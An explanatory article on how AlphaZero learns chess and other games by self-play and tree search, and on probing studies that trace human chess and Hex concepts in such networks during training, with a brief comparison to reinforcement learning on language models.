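# What AlphaZero and similar systems learn from self-play, and what it suggests about reinforcement learning on language models

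## How AlphaZero learns from random weights

In late 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Earlier champion programs relied on human expertise that programmers had written into them by hand. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no human games. The program began by playing at random and played millions of games against itself (self-play). It improved through reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score for the outcome, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that in chess it overtook Stockfish, winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, after four hours of training. The finished program then played Stockfish 100 times at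 a minute a move, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

AlphaZero starts reinforcement learning from random weights, whereas language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start it after pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a large amount of human text, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. This can require more than familiarity with wording. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a model needs the method of multiplication to continue a worked multiplication correctly, and the rules of chess to continue chess games. Training after this stage is called post-training. Developers reward the answers they prefer, and they run reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*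 (2026), gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), for example, describes a reinforcement learning recipe that sustains improvement over long runs.

AlphaZero shows how far reinforcement learning can go without human examples. This raises the question of whether enough reinforcement learning would replace what a language model learned in pretraining, or whether the model would keep reusing it however long the training ran. Marks and colleagues lean towards reuse for present models and say they are uncertain about future ones.

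### The network

AlphaZero is built around a neural network, which is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, starting with numbers that describe the input, and the last layer produces the output. The weights are the strengths of the connections between layers. Training changes them, but they stay fixed while the network runs. The activations are the numbers that each layer produces for a particular input, so they differ from one chess position to the next even though the weights are the same. The network develops useful intermediate patterns through training, without anyone writing them in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network, where early layers may come to detect edges and later ones faces, because weights that do so lead to fewer mistakes. Before training, the weights are random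 and the output is meaningless.

In chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8×8. Fourteen grids describe a single position. Twelve of them mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these fourteen grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven grids hold the side to move, castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress, which matters for the fifty-move draw rule. The grids are always oriented to the point of view of the player to move.

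The body of the network that researchers later studied consists of 20 residual blocks. Each block contains two convolutions, which compute new numbers for each square from the 3×3 patch of squares around it, using the same weights for every square. The block then adds its result to the numbers it received, so information from earlier blocks can pass through largely unchanged. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. Because each convolution reaches only one square further, the network needs several layers to trace a bishop's diagonal across the board, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

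The last block feeds two outputs. The policy, written $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. The value, $v$, is a number between −1 and +1 that gives the expected result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

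### The search

AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. Pairing a search function with an evaluation function is an old idea in computer chess, which Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In AlphaZero, the network provides the evaluation, and the search is Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that runs outside the network and calls it repeatedly.

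The search builds up a tree of possible continuations through many small passes, or simulations. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which gives a compact account of the algorithm, divides a simulation into three phases:

- **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree. At each step it favours moves that have led to good values so far, that the policy rates as likely, and that earlier simulations have seldom visited.
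- **Expansion.** When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network there once, which yields probabilities for the next moves and a value for the position.
- **Backpropagation.** It carries that value back up the path and updates the average for every move along the way.

During training AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move and then counts how many of them went through each of the available moves. The counts become a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is:

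$$\pi_a = \frac{n_a^{1/\tau}}{n_1^{1/\tau} + n_2^{1/\tau} + \dots + n_k^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of visits to move $a$, $k$ is the number of moves available in the position, and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most visited move. With $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts. If 600 simulations went through one move and the other 200 through another, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

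These probabilities are usually better than the policy the search started from, and the method depends on this improvement. The starting policy comes from one pass through the network, while the search runs the network on hundreds of later positions. The search also applies the rules of the game, so a simulation that reaches checkmate receives the true result instead of the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues also argue that Monte Carlo tree search handles evaluation errors better than alpha-beta search, which conventional chess programs use. Alpha-beta search values a position by the single best line for both sides, so it tends to carry the largest error up to the current position. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors partly cancel.

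### The training target

The program plays both sides of a game, choosing each move from the search probabilities. When the game ends, the rules determine its result, $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program stores each position with its search probabilities $\pi$ and with $z$, which is the position's value target. The value target for an opening position therefore depends on every later move by both sides, including blunders. A single result is weak evidence of a position's value, so the network has to learn from the average over very many games.

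Training then adjusts the network so that its own outputs come closer to the stored ones. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If the network predicted 0.2 for a position, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 when the player to move won and (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 when that player lost. The second term, the cross-entropy, measures how poorly the policy matches the search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and the policy gave each 0.5, the term is about 0.69. If the policy had matched the search exactly, the term would be about 0.56, its lowest possible value here. In the last term, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly training discourages large weights. For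 each weight, gradient descent works out which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight slightly that way. One such update to all the weights is a training step.

The improved network goes back into self-play, where it guides a stronger search, and the stronger search supplies better targets. Although the network learns from a search that depends on the network itself, it can still improve because games end in a real result. At first the policy and value are noise, and the only real information about chess comes from finished games and from simulations that happen to reach the end of a game. Accurate values then have to spread backwards from positions close to mate towards the opening.

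### The runs that researchers later studied

Silver and colleagues trained their chess system for 700,000 steps, which took nine hours and 44 million games. To see how chess knowledge develops, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several more times, from different random weights, for a million steps each, a length they call arbitrary and slightly longer than the original. The journal version, published the following year as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), reports the same main settings.

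| Setting | Value in the chess runs |
|---|---|
| Network | 20 residual blocks, 16,384 activations after each |
| Search in self-play | 800 simulations a move |
| Batch | 4,096 positions a training step |
| Length of run | 1,000,000 training steps |
| Buffer of training data | the latest 1,000,000 positions, at most 30 from one game |
| Self-play network | replaced by the newest version every 1,000 steps |
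| Longest game | 512 plies (a ply is one move by one side) |

To keep the games varied, the program mixes random noise into the policy before searching and chooses each of the first thirty plies at random, weighted by visit counts. After that, it always plays the most visited move. In 80% of games, it saves time by resigning once the expected score falls to 5% or less. It plays the other 20% to the end.

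The buffer is a queue. New self-play games go in at one end and old ones drop out at the other, and each training step draws its positions from whatever the queue holds at that moment. Before the first step the program fills it with a million positions from completely random games, which at 30 positions a game takes more than 33,000 games. They do not last long:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ positions}}{4{,}096 \text{ positions a step}} \approx 244 \text{ steps}$$

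Training uses up the initial stock of games before step 250, which is 0.025% of the way through the run. The network learns only a little from them. McGrath and colleagues mention that it starts to put most of its probability on legal moves.

Random play continues after that point because the network that generates the games changes only every 1,000 steps. The games that arrive between steps 250 and 1,000 still come from the initial random weights, with only the search to improve on them. By step 25,000 the self-play network has changed 25 times, so whatever the network learns tens of thousands of steps into the run is not a delayed effect of the random games running out. The exact timing depends on the settings, and McGrath and colleagues say that updating the self-play network more or less often would shift it. Step counts from these runs are therefore best read as an order of events.

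At each refresh, the program saved a checkpoint, or copy of the network, to disk, which left about a thousand checkpoints from every run. McGrath and colleagues examine the policy and value from these checkpoints without the search, so their findings concern what the weights have learned. The complete program plays a good deal better than the network alone.

### What "from scratch" means

DeepMind's own account of the system, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), describes it as having "taught itself from scratch". The phrase has an exact sense: training from scratch is reinforcement learning that starts from random weights and uses no human examples. It does not mean that the developers supplied nothing. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built in, and it comes to more than the phrase suggests:

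- The rules, complete and exact. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to recognise when a game is over, and to score it.
- The encoding of the board and of the moves, which reflects castling, repetition, promotion and the ways in which pieces move.
- A network whose shape matches the grid of the board, here a convolutional one.
- The typical number of legal moves in each game, which sets the amount of exploration noise.
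- A maximum length for chess and shogi games, after which the program records a draw.

The list leaves out the tree search because the search is a general method that works the same way in all three games, but it is still a powerful human design. The training settings also reflect human choices, since McGrath and colleagues used the configuration that had produced the strongest play in a systematic comparison.

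The way moves are encoded made little difference to how well AlphaZero learned chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues also tried a flat list of all possible moves, and the final strength was almost identical, though training was slightly slower. The encoding of the board does supply some chess knowledge. Each type of piece has its own grid, so the network is given the distinction between queens and pawns but still has to learn that a queen is worth more. Stockfish came with piece values, measures of king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero received none of these, so any trace of them in its network must come from play.

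By the same definition, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, AlphaGo, did not learn from scratch, because its training included 30 million positions (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026) from human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did learn from scratch. Like AlphaGo, language models do not start reinforcement learning from scratch, because they have already learned from human text in pretraining.

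## What it means for a network to represent a concept

Finding chess knowledge in AlphaZero's network is not straightforward because nobody assigned a meaning, such as "king safety", to any of the 16,384 numbers that each block produces. Researchers therefore choose a concept they can define exactly and try to predict its value from those numbers.

### Concepts as functions of the position

For McGrath and colleagues, a concept is any function that takes the network's input, $\mathbf{z}_0$, and returns a number. "Has both bishops" is about as easy as a concept gets:

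$$c(\mathbf{z}_0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Anyone who can see the board can work out the concept's value, and everyone will get the same answer. Other concepts, such as the difference in pawns, have whole-number values, and some have values on a continuous scale.

King safety is harder to define. Most players would agree that a castled king behind three unmoved pawns is safer than a king stuck in the centre on an open file, but they have no agreed scale for how much safer, and they disagree about plenty of positions in between. Researchers need a formula that settles those cases before they can look for the concept in a network. Chess engines already contain such formulas, and McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. A result for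 "king safety" therefore measures agreement with Stockfish's version of it. Poor agreement could mean that the network has no such concept, or that it evaluates king safety differently from Stockfish, perhaps better.

### The linear probe

The tool for reading a concept off the activations is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum. For the activations $z_1, z_2, \dots$ after block $d$, the probe computes

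$$g(\mathbf{z}_d) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{16384}\, z_{16384} + b$$

For a yes/no concept, the probe also passes this sum through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and an answer above 0.5 counts as a yes. Training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the following quantity, taken over $N$ positions, as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(g(\mathbf{z}_d^{(j)}) - c(\mathbf{z}_0^{(j)})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |w_i|$$

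The first part is the average squared error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every nonzero weight. Training therefore sets many weights to exactly zero and keeps those that improve the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers choose the value that gives the best predictions on positions held out from training. Without the penalty, a probe with more than 16,000 weights could fit chance patterns in its training set. The chess network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

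McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. They sampled up to 100,000 of the remaining positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. They trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint they examined, so the scores show when in training a concept became readable and how deep in the network.

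### Scores

For concepts with numerical values, the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean}}$$

Suppose the true values in four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 0.2, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.8. The errors are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.10. The mean of the true values is 1.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 5. The score is 1 − 0.10/5 = 0.98. A probe that predicted 1.5 for every position would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0.

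For yes/no concepts, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. Guessing gets half the answers right and scores 0, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and a perfect one scores 1. This only works if the positions contain equal numbers of yes and no cases. If the opponent's queen were open to capture in 5% of positions, a probe that always answered no would be right 95% of the time and score 0.9. McGrath and colleagues therefore balanced the cases, which left only 50,363 training positions for the concept with the fewest.

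The two kinds of score are on different scales. An $r^2$ of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, while a yes/no score of 0.8 means one wrong answer in every ten positions.

### Controls

A high score alone does not show that the network learned the concept in training, so McGrath and colleagues compare their scores with those from three controls.

One control is to train the probe on the raw input instead of the activations. The difference in pawns, for example, is already a weighted sum of the input, with a weight of 1 on each square of one player's pawn grid and −1 on each square of the other's. A probe on the input can compute this exactly, so a perfect score ten blocks later would be no evidence that the network had learned anything about pawns. If the score is low on the input and high in a later block, the network's computation produced the improvement.

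That computation might still have nothing to do with training. Even a network with random weights mixes the 119 × 64 = 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new ones, more than twice as many for the probe to combine, and some of those mixtures could happen to be useful. Probing the network at step 0, before any training, shows how much of the score comes from this effect.

The remaining control replaces the concept's values with random targets and trains the probe as before. No probe should be able to predict random numbers for positions outside its training set, so success would mean the procedure was flawed, for example because the same positions appeared in both the training and test sets. McGrath and colleagues report scores of zero everywhere.

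### Why a later layer can score higher than the input

The input contains the whole position, and the network computes its activations from that input by a fixed calculation, so they cannot contain any information about the position that the input lacks. Even so, a probe can do better on block 10 than on the input itself.

What the network can do is put the information into a form that is easier to read. Whether White is in check makes a good example. Put a black king on h7, leave the rest of the board empty apart from a black rook and the white king, and consider four positions:

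| Black rook | White king | White in check? | Probe's sum on the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| d8 | d1 | yes | rook on d8 + king on d1 |
| e8 | e1 | yes | rook on e8 + king on e1 |
| d8 | e1 | no | rook on d8 + king on e1 |
| e8 | d1 | no | rook on e8 + king on d1 |

In a weighted sum, a piece on a given square always contributes the same amount, regardless of where the other pieces are. The two "yes" rows therefore have the same combined total as the two "no" rows, so no choice of weights can put both "yes" rows above a threshold and both "no" rows below it, even though the input fully determines the answer. A network can solve the problem by computing, in an intermediate layer, a number that is large only when the rook and the king are on the same file. A weighted sum of that layer's outputs can then give the answer.

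McGrath and colleagues connect this to predictive V-information, which measures how much information a predictor with limited abilities can extract from some data. For a predictor restricted to weighted sums, the measure is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best probe. A rising score means that the network makes more of the information available to such a predictor.

The probe is therefore deliberately simple. A large neural network trained as a probe could learn to detect check from the raw input, so its success would be evidence about the probe rather than about the network being studied. However, a low score from a simple probe shows only that no weighted sum of the activations recovers the concept. The activations may still encode it in another form.

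Researchers had used probes on language models for years, mostly to look for grammar, and had argued about what the scores mean. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), by Lovering, Forde and colleagues, applies probing to an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex and discusses several criticisms of the method. John Hewitt and Percy Liang argued in 2019 that accuracy alone means little and that researchers should report only the gain over a control task. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov found in 2020 that a measure of how easily a probe can detect a concept gives more stable results than accuracy. The measure can distinguish a concept that a probe learns from a few examples from one that requires many, even if the probes end up equally accurate. The Hex study focuses mainly on another criticism, that a network may encode information without using it.

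### Encoding a concept, using it, and having the human version

A good score, with the controls in place, supports the claim that the network encodes a concept. It does not by itself show that the network uses the concept in computing its policy or value, or that the network has the human concept rather than something that usually goes along with it.

A network can encode something it does not use. The input to AlphaZero's chess network includes the move count, and each block adds its result to the numbers it received. A probe might find the move count in the last block's output only because no block had overwritten it.

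In games between good players, a queen is rarely open to capture except in the middle of a trade, when one side has just taken a queen and the other is about to take back. A probe trained on these positions to detect the human concept "the opponent's queen can be captured" could therefore score well by detecting queen trades, but it would fail on a queen left open to capture by mistake. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs capture correlation, not causation.

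The obvious way to test whether a network uses a concept is to change that concept, keep everything else the same, and watch the network's output. In chess this is close to impossible. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e3, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between them are empty. The queen is pinned because if it leaves the e-file, the rook attacks the king. A researcher could edit the position to remove the pin, but the edit would almost certainly change other concepts too, so a change in the network's evaluation might not be due to the pin.

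- Moving the white king to f1 frees the queen but changes the king's safety.
- Moving the rook to d8 ends the pin, but it also ends the attack on the queen and puts a rook on a different file.
- Taking the rook off the board changes the material by about five pawns.
- Putting a white knight on e2 shields the king, adds a piece to White's side and leaves the queen under attack.

Every edit changes something else that matters to the evaluation. The same problem affects the probe's training data, because a piece that pins a queen to its king also attacks that queen. A probe for "pinned queen" can classify most positions correctly by detecting only whether the queen is attacked.

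### What interventions add

An intervention changes the activations inside the running network while keeping the board the same. In the example, a researcher would run the network on the position with the pinned queen and record the policy and value. The researcher would then run it again, pause after some block, and shift the activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weights, which lowers the probe's sum, until the probe's output changed from yes to no. The remaining blocks would run on the altered activations. If the policy now gave high probability to queen moves off the e-file, that would indicate that the later blocks depend on whatever the researcher changed. As a control, the researcher would shift the activations by the same amount in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance will alter the output. Another version copies in activations that the network produced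 for a similar position without the pin.

Intervening on a network's activations gives direct evidence of whether it uses a concept, which a probe cannot, but the results are somewhat ambiguous. If the output stays the same, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or a later block may recompute it from the positions of the pieces. If the output changes, a direction meant to represent a pin may also have carried other information, such as an attack on the queen. The weights that best read a concept are also not always the best direction for changing it, and a large shift can produce activations that no real position would. An intervention is therefore better evidence that the network uses some information than that this information is exactly the human concept.

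Lovering and colleagues tested whether the program used a concept by setting up positions in which it would lose unless it played according to that concept. They did not run interventions, and neither did McGrath and colleagues, but later researchers did, to study look-ahead in chess networks.

### Hex as a test case

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board, and the game cannot end in a draw. With perfect play, the first player (Black) wins. Lovering and colleagues used programs that Andy Jones had trained with AlphaZero's approach on a 9×9 board. The main one has an eight-layer network with 512 neurons per layer and runs a search of 64 simulations. They report that it won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a conventional program that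 plays perfectly on boards of this size. The program is therefore strong but still makes losing mistakes.

Hex players have names for many useful patterns, and the study took nine of them from guides to the game:

| Concept | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Bridge | Two pieces with two empty cells between them; if the opponent fills one, the owner fills the other and connects |
| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Larger patterns that offer several ways to connect the owner's pieces |
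| Edge template | A piece that the opponent cannot cut off from a nearby edge |
| Ladder bottleneck | The attacker pushes along an edge, and the defender can block every step and wins in the end |
| Ladder escape | The attacker already has a piece in the path of the ladder and so breaks through |
| Dead cell | An empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it |
| Captured cell | An empty cell that one player in effect already owns, because that player can make an intrusion there worthless |

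Dead and captured cells are negative concepts, which mark moves a player should avoid. The other seven are positive and point to good moves. The study also separates short-term from long-term versions of a pattern. A bridge is short-term if its ends already connect to the player's edges, so completing it wins the game. A bridge in the middle of an open board is long-term, because it helps but does not win by itself.

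In Hex, the researchers avoided part of the confounder problem by generating boards instead of collecting them from games. For each concept they made 2,500 boards, placing the pattern somewhere and scattering enemy pieces around it. They made the boards without the concept by moving the pattern's pieces to random cells. Both kinds of board have the same number of pieces, so a probe cannot succeed by counting them, as it might with chess positions from real games. The drawback is that many of these boards would never arise in play.

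Their control follows Hewitt and Liang. They scrambled the boards by moving every cell to a different, randomly chosen position, the same way for every board. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, since anyone who knew the scrambling could undo it, but it makes no sense as a Hex position. They then ran the network on the scrambled boards, trained a second probe on those activations, and subtracted its accuracy from the original probe's to get what they call selectivity. If the original probe were right 95% of the time and the second 70%, the selectivity would be 25 points, which is the part of the accuracy that depends on the network's handling of real Hex patterns.

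### What the probes read, and what the program did

After training, the probes detected both short-term and long-term concepts well above the control, with somewhat lower selectivity for the long-term ones. Selectivity was also low for the two ladder concepts, because ladders lie along the edges and come in few configurations, so a probe can detect them fairly well even on scrambled boards. Their low selectivity therefore has little to do with the network.

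For the behavioural tests of each positive concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards on which the program wins if it plays the moves the concept calls for and loses otherwise. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells, and the program must fill the other. They used forced positions because the training loss rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one example, Black could win at once by filling one cell or a turn later by filling another, and in most of 100 runs the search favoured the slower move. Without forced positions, the program passed less often, although it may have learned the pattern and been taking a slower route to the same win.

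By the end of training, the program could use all seven positive concepts to win. Probing accuracy and playing strength also rose together, so the different kinds of evidence mostly agree. Lovering and colleagues point out a possible confounder in the tests. On every board the opponent is about to complete a chain, so a program that generally blocks chains would pass some tests without knowing anything about bridges or crescents. The researchers take the differences in pass rates between concepts as a sign that the particular patterns still matter.

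The probes detected dead and captured cells less well, and at the end of training the program still made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests. This may be less of a failure than it looks, because the tests did not force the program to avoid such moves. The researchers let it play on against itself and checked whether it ever filled a useless cell, which does no harm to a player whose win is already secure. The network may barely represent dead cells, or it may represent them even though the concept rarely affects the result. Lovering and colleagues think the second is plausible, and warn that some concepts people find useful and can even prove may be unimportant to a program.

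### Where short-term and long-term concepts sit

In all four Hex networks tested, which had two, four or eight layers, probes detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term concepts best in the final layers. The researchers suggest two reasons. Short-term concepts depend on whether a pattern on the board connects to the edges, which may take more layers to compute. They also bear directly on the next move, which the network chooses right after its last layer.

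The way the boards were made suggests another possibility. On a short-term board, the player with the pattern has almost won, and moving the pattern's pieces elsewhere is likely to break the chain too. A probe on the final layers could tell the two kinds of board apart by detecting whether a player is about to win, which the network has to compute there anyway for its value output. The finding would then be partly about the value of the position rather than the bridge. An intervention on the final layers could help separate the two if it changed the probe's reading for "bridge" but left the network's estimate of who is winning unchanged.

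### Whether the search or the network comes first

The program began to improve on the behavioural tests about halfway through training. At earlier stages, it passed more often with the search than the policy did alone. Lovering and colleagues found that performance on these tests rose 5% above its starting level before the probes' accuracy did. They think the search finds a concept first, and the network then absorbs it by training to match the search's move probabilities.

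This fits the way AlphaZero trains, but the reverse order was also possible. The network might have learned from finished games that positions with a bridge tend to be won, and the search might then have played for bridges because their values were high. The tests may also favour the search because they place the win only a few moves away, where the search can find it by trying legal moves even if the network is still poor. No behavioural test covered the long-term concepts, for which 64 simulations would often be too few to reach the end of the game. The network may learn those concepts first.

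The search's score for the correct move began to stand out from the scores for other moves well before the program could reliably play that move. Unlike AlphaZero's convolutional chess network, this network receives the board as a flat list of cells, and nothing in its design indicates which cells touch. To test whether it was learning the board's geometry first, Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights for every pair of cells. By about three quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours. But the match between similar weights and neighbouring cells only started to improve halfway through, after the program had begun to pass tests that depend on which cells connect.

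## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero: which, when and where

Chess has far more named concepts than Hex, and many are harder to define. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network for 209 of them, 93 from Stockfish 8 and 116 that they programmed themselves. The Stockfish concepts cover broad topics such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and a total score combines them. The custom concepts are narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, whether a player has a bishop pinned to the king, and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

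The researchers plot the scores for each concept on a grid of training step against network depth, which they call a "what-when-where plot". Each cell shows how well a probe predicts the concept from one block of one checkpoint. The controls are the raw input, at depth 0, and the untrained network, at step 0. The researchers used the same positions from human games for every checkpoint, so a change in the score has to come from the network.

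### When concepts become readable

Probes predict Stockfish's total score poorly for the first 16,000 training steps. Their accuracy then climbs, and from 64,000 steps onwards they account for more than 75% of the variation after ten blocks of the network. The improvement levels off at around 128,000 steps. Many other concepts follow a similar pattern, with probes predicting them poorly until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through the run, and then improving quickly. McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a second training run, started from different random weights, and the plots looked much the same.

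The result for the total score is perhaps the least surprising. AlphaZero is trained to predict who will win, and Stockfish's total score estimates who is winning, so the two should often agree if both are accurate. Narrower concepts, such as checks and pins, are better evidence of what the network learned along the way, because the training loss has no term for representing them.

### Where in the network they appear

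Scores for check, being able to capture the opponent's queen, and Stockfish's "threats" all rise over the first several blocks. Each convolution covers only a small area of the board, so an early block can detect a threat to a queen from a nearby piece but not from one at the far end of a diagonal.

Most scores stop rising around block 10. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the second half of the network either chooses between moves or computes features that are not on their list of concepts.

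In well-trained networks, probes predict Stockfish's values for threats, material and imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) best from an early block, and their accuracy drops sharply in later blocks. The network may use the information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Its evaluation may also diverge from Stockfish's. For threats, the match with Stockfish improved as AlphaZero got stronger and then got worse, and earlier analysts of AlphaZero's games concluded that it evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8. The probes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

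The design of the probe also affects the results. A weighted sum of the raw input could give the exact difference in material between the two sides, but it would need a separate weight for each type of piece on each square, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The probes could read each side's own piece count from the input, but the difference became predictable only after training, and more so in deeper blocks. McGrath and colleagues infer that later blocks hold the difference in a small number of activations.

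Pawn concepts scored worst. The number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's bishop was hard to predict even where its score was highest, and a few concepts scored near zero everywhere. The penalty may have lowered these scores too, since a board usually has more pawns than any other kind of piece and a probe needs more weights to track them. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero neglects pawn structure.

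### Queen trades and mate threats

The probe for the total score was badly wrong on a few test positions. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of its predictions at block 10 of the final network, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

These positions tend to come from the middle of a queen trade, when Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's formula scores the pieces on the board at that moment, with White a queen down, whereas the probe's prediction is closer to the position's value after White recaptures. This flaw in the formula does little harm in Stockfish because its search continues through a sequence of captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's simulations can stop halfway through a trade, and the network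 must then evaluate the position as it stands, so it helps if the network already takes the next capture into account.

The researchers found this pattern without looking for it, in the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, and they did not tune the cutoff. Still, it is based on a dozen positions, and the evidence is indirect because it comes from the errors of a probe trained to match Stockfish.

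McGrath and colleagues found another sign of look-ahead in a concept called "mate threat", which is true when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. A probe's score for this concept rises through the whole depth of the network. They conclude that the network itself, not only the search, computes at least one move ahead, including the opponent's possible moves. Training encourages this because the policy has to match the results of a search that looks ahead. But a probe could do fairly well on mate threats by detecting a king with few escape squares and an enemy queen nearby, even if the network hadn't worked through any particular move. Interventions later gave stronger evidence of look-ahead, over several moves.

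### What the value output depends on

A readable concept need not affect the network's evaluation. To study that relationship, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and tried to predict the value output $v$ directly from the concepts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n + b)$$

The $c$'s are the values of the concepts in a position, the $w$'s are weights fitted on 100,000 positions, and tanh maps the sum to between −1 and +1, as the network's own last step does. If a knight had a weight of 0.6 and a pawn 0.2, a player up a knight and down a pawn would have a sum of 0.4 and a predicted value of about 0.38. Repeating the fit for successive checkpoints shows how the network's evaluation changes over training.

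They first used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled near the values beginners learn: 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This is some of the cleanest evidence in the study, because counting pieces involves no judgement and nobody gave AlphaZero these values.

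They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts, scaled so that their weights are comparable. In the 2021 version of the study, material begins to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. The 2022 version averages over three training runs and finds weak effects earlier. Material and space (room to manoeuvre in the centre) differ detectably from zero at 2,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility only after 8,000, with large increases from 32,000. Imbalance has almost no effect, which fits the finding that probes cannot read it from the last block.

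An article from ChessBase calls this order "surprisingly human-like", since human beginners also start by counting pieces. The game itself may explain much of the resemblance. An extra queen wins games even for a player who moves almost at random, whereas an exposed king does little harm until the opponent is good enough to attack it. A person or program that improves by playing opponents of its own strength would then learn the value of material before king safety. The exact weights are less reliable than the order, because the concepts overlap (an attack on the king is often also a threat) and a fit of this kind can shift weight from one to another.

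### Opening play

The changes in the network's evaluation roughly coincide with changes in the moves it prefers. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained policy gives them roughly equal probability. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If all 20 possible first moves were equally likely, the entropy of White's first move would be $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, AlphaZero's entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three training runs. The average, 2.86 bits, is equivalent to a choice between about seven equally likely moves. Human first moves became more varied over time, the opposite of AlphaZero's. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen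 to 1.87 bits in top-level play, as players took up other first moves.

McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear. It may lie in how people and networks learn, but the two records also contain different kinds of games. The human record consists of games by fairly expert players who had learned from one another, while AlphaZero's includes games it played as a beginner. AlphaZero's final figure is also hard to compare with the human one because its training games included deliberate random noise and random choices among the early moves, which keep some probability on every first move.

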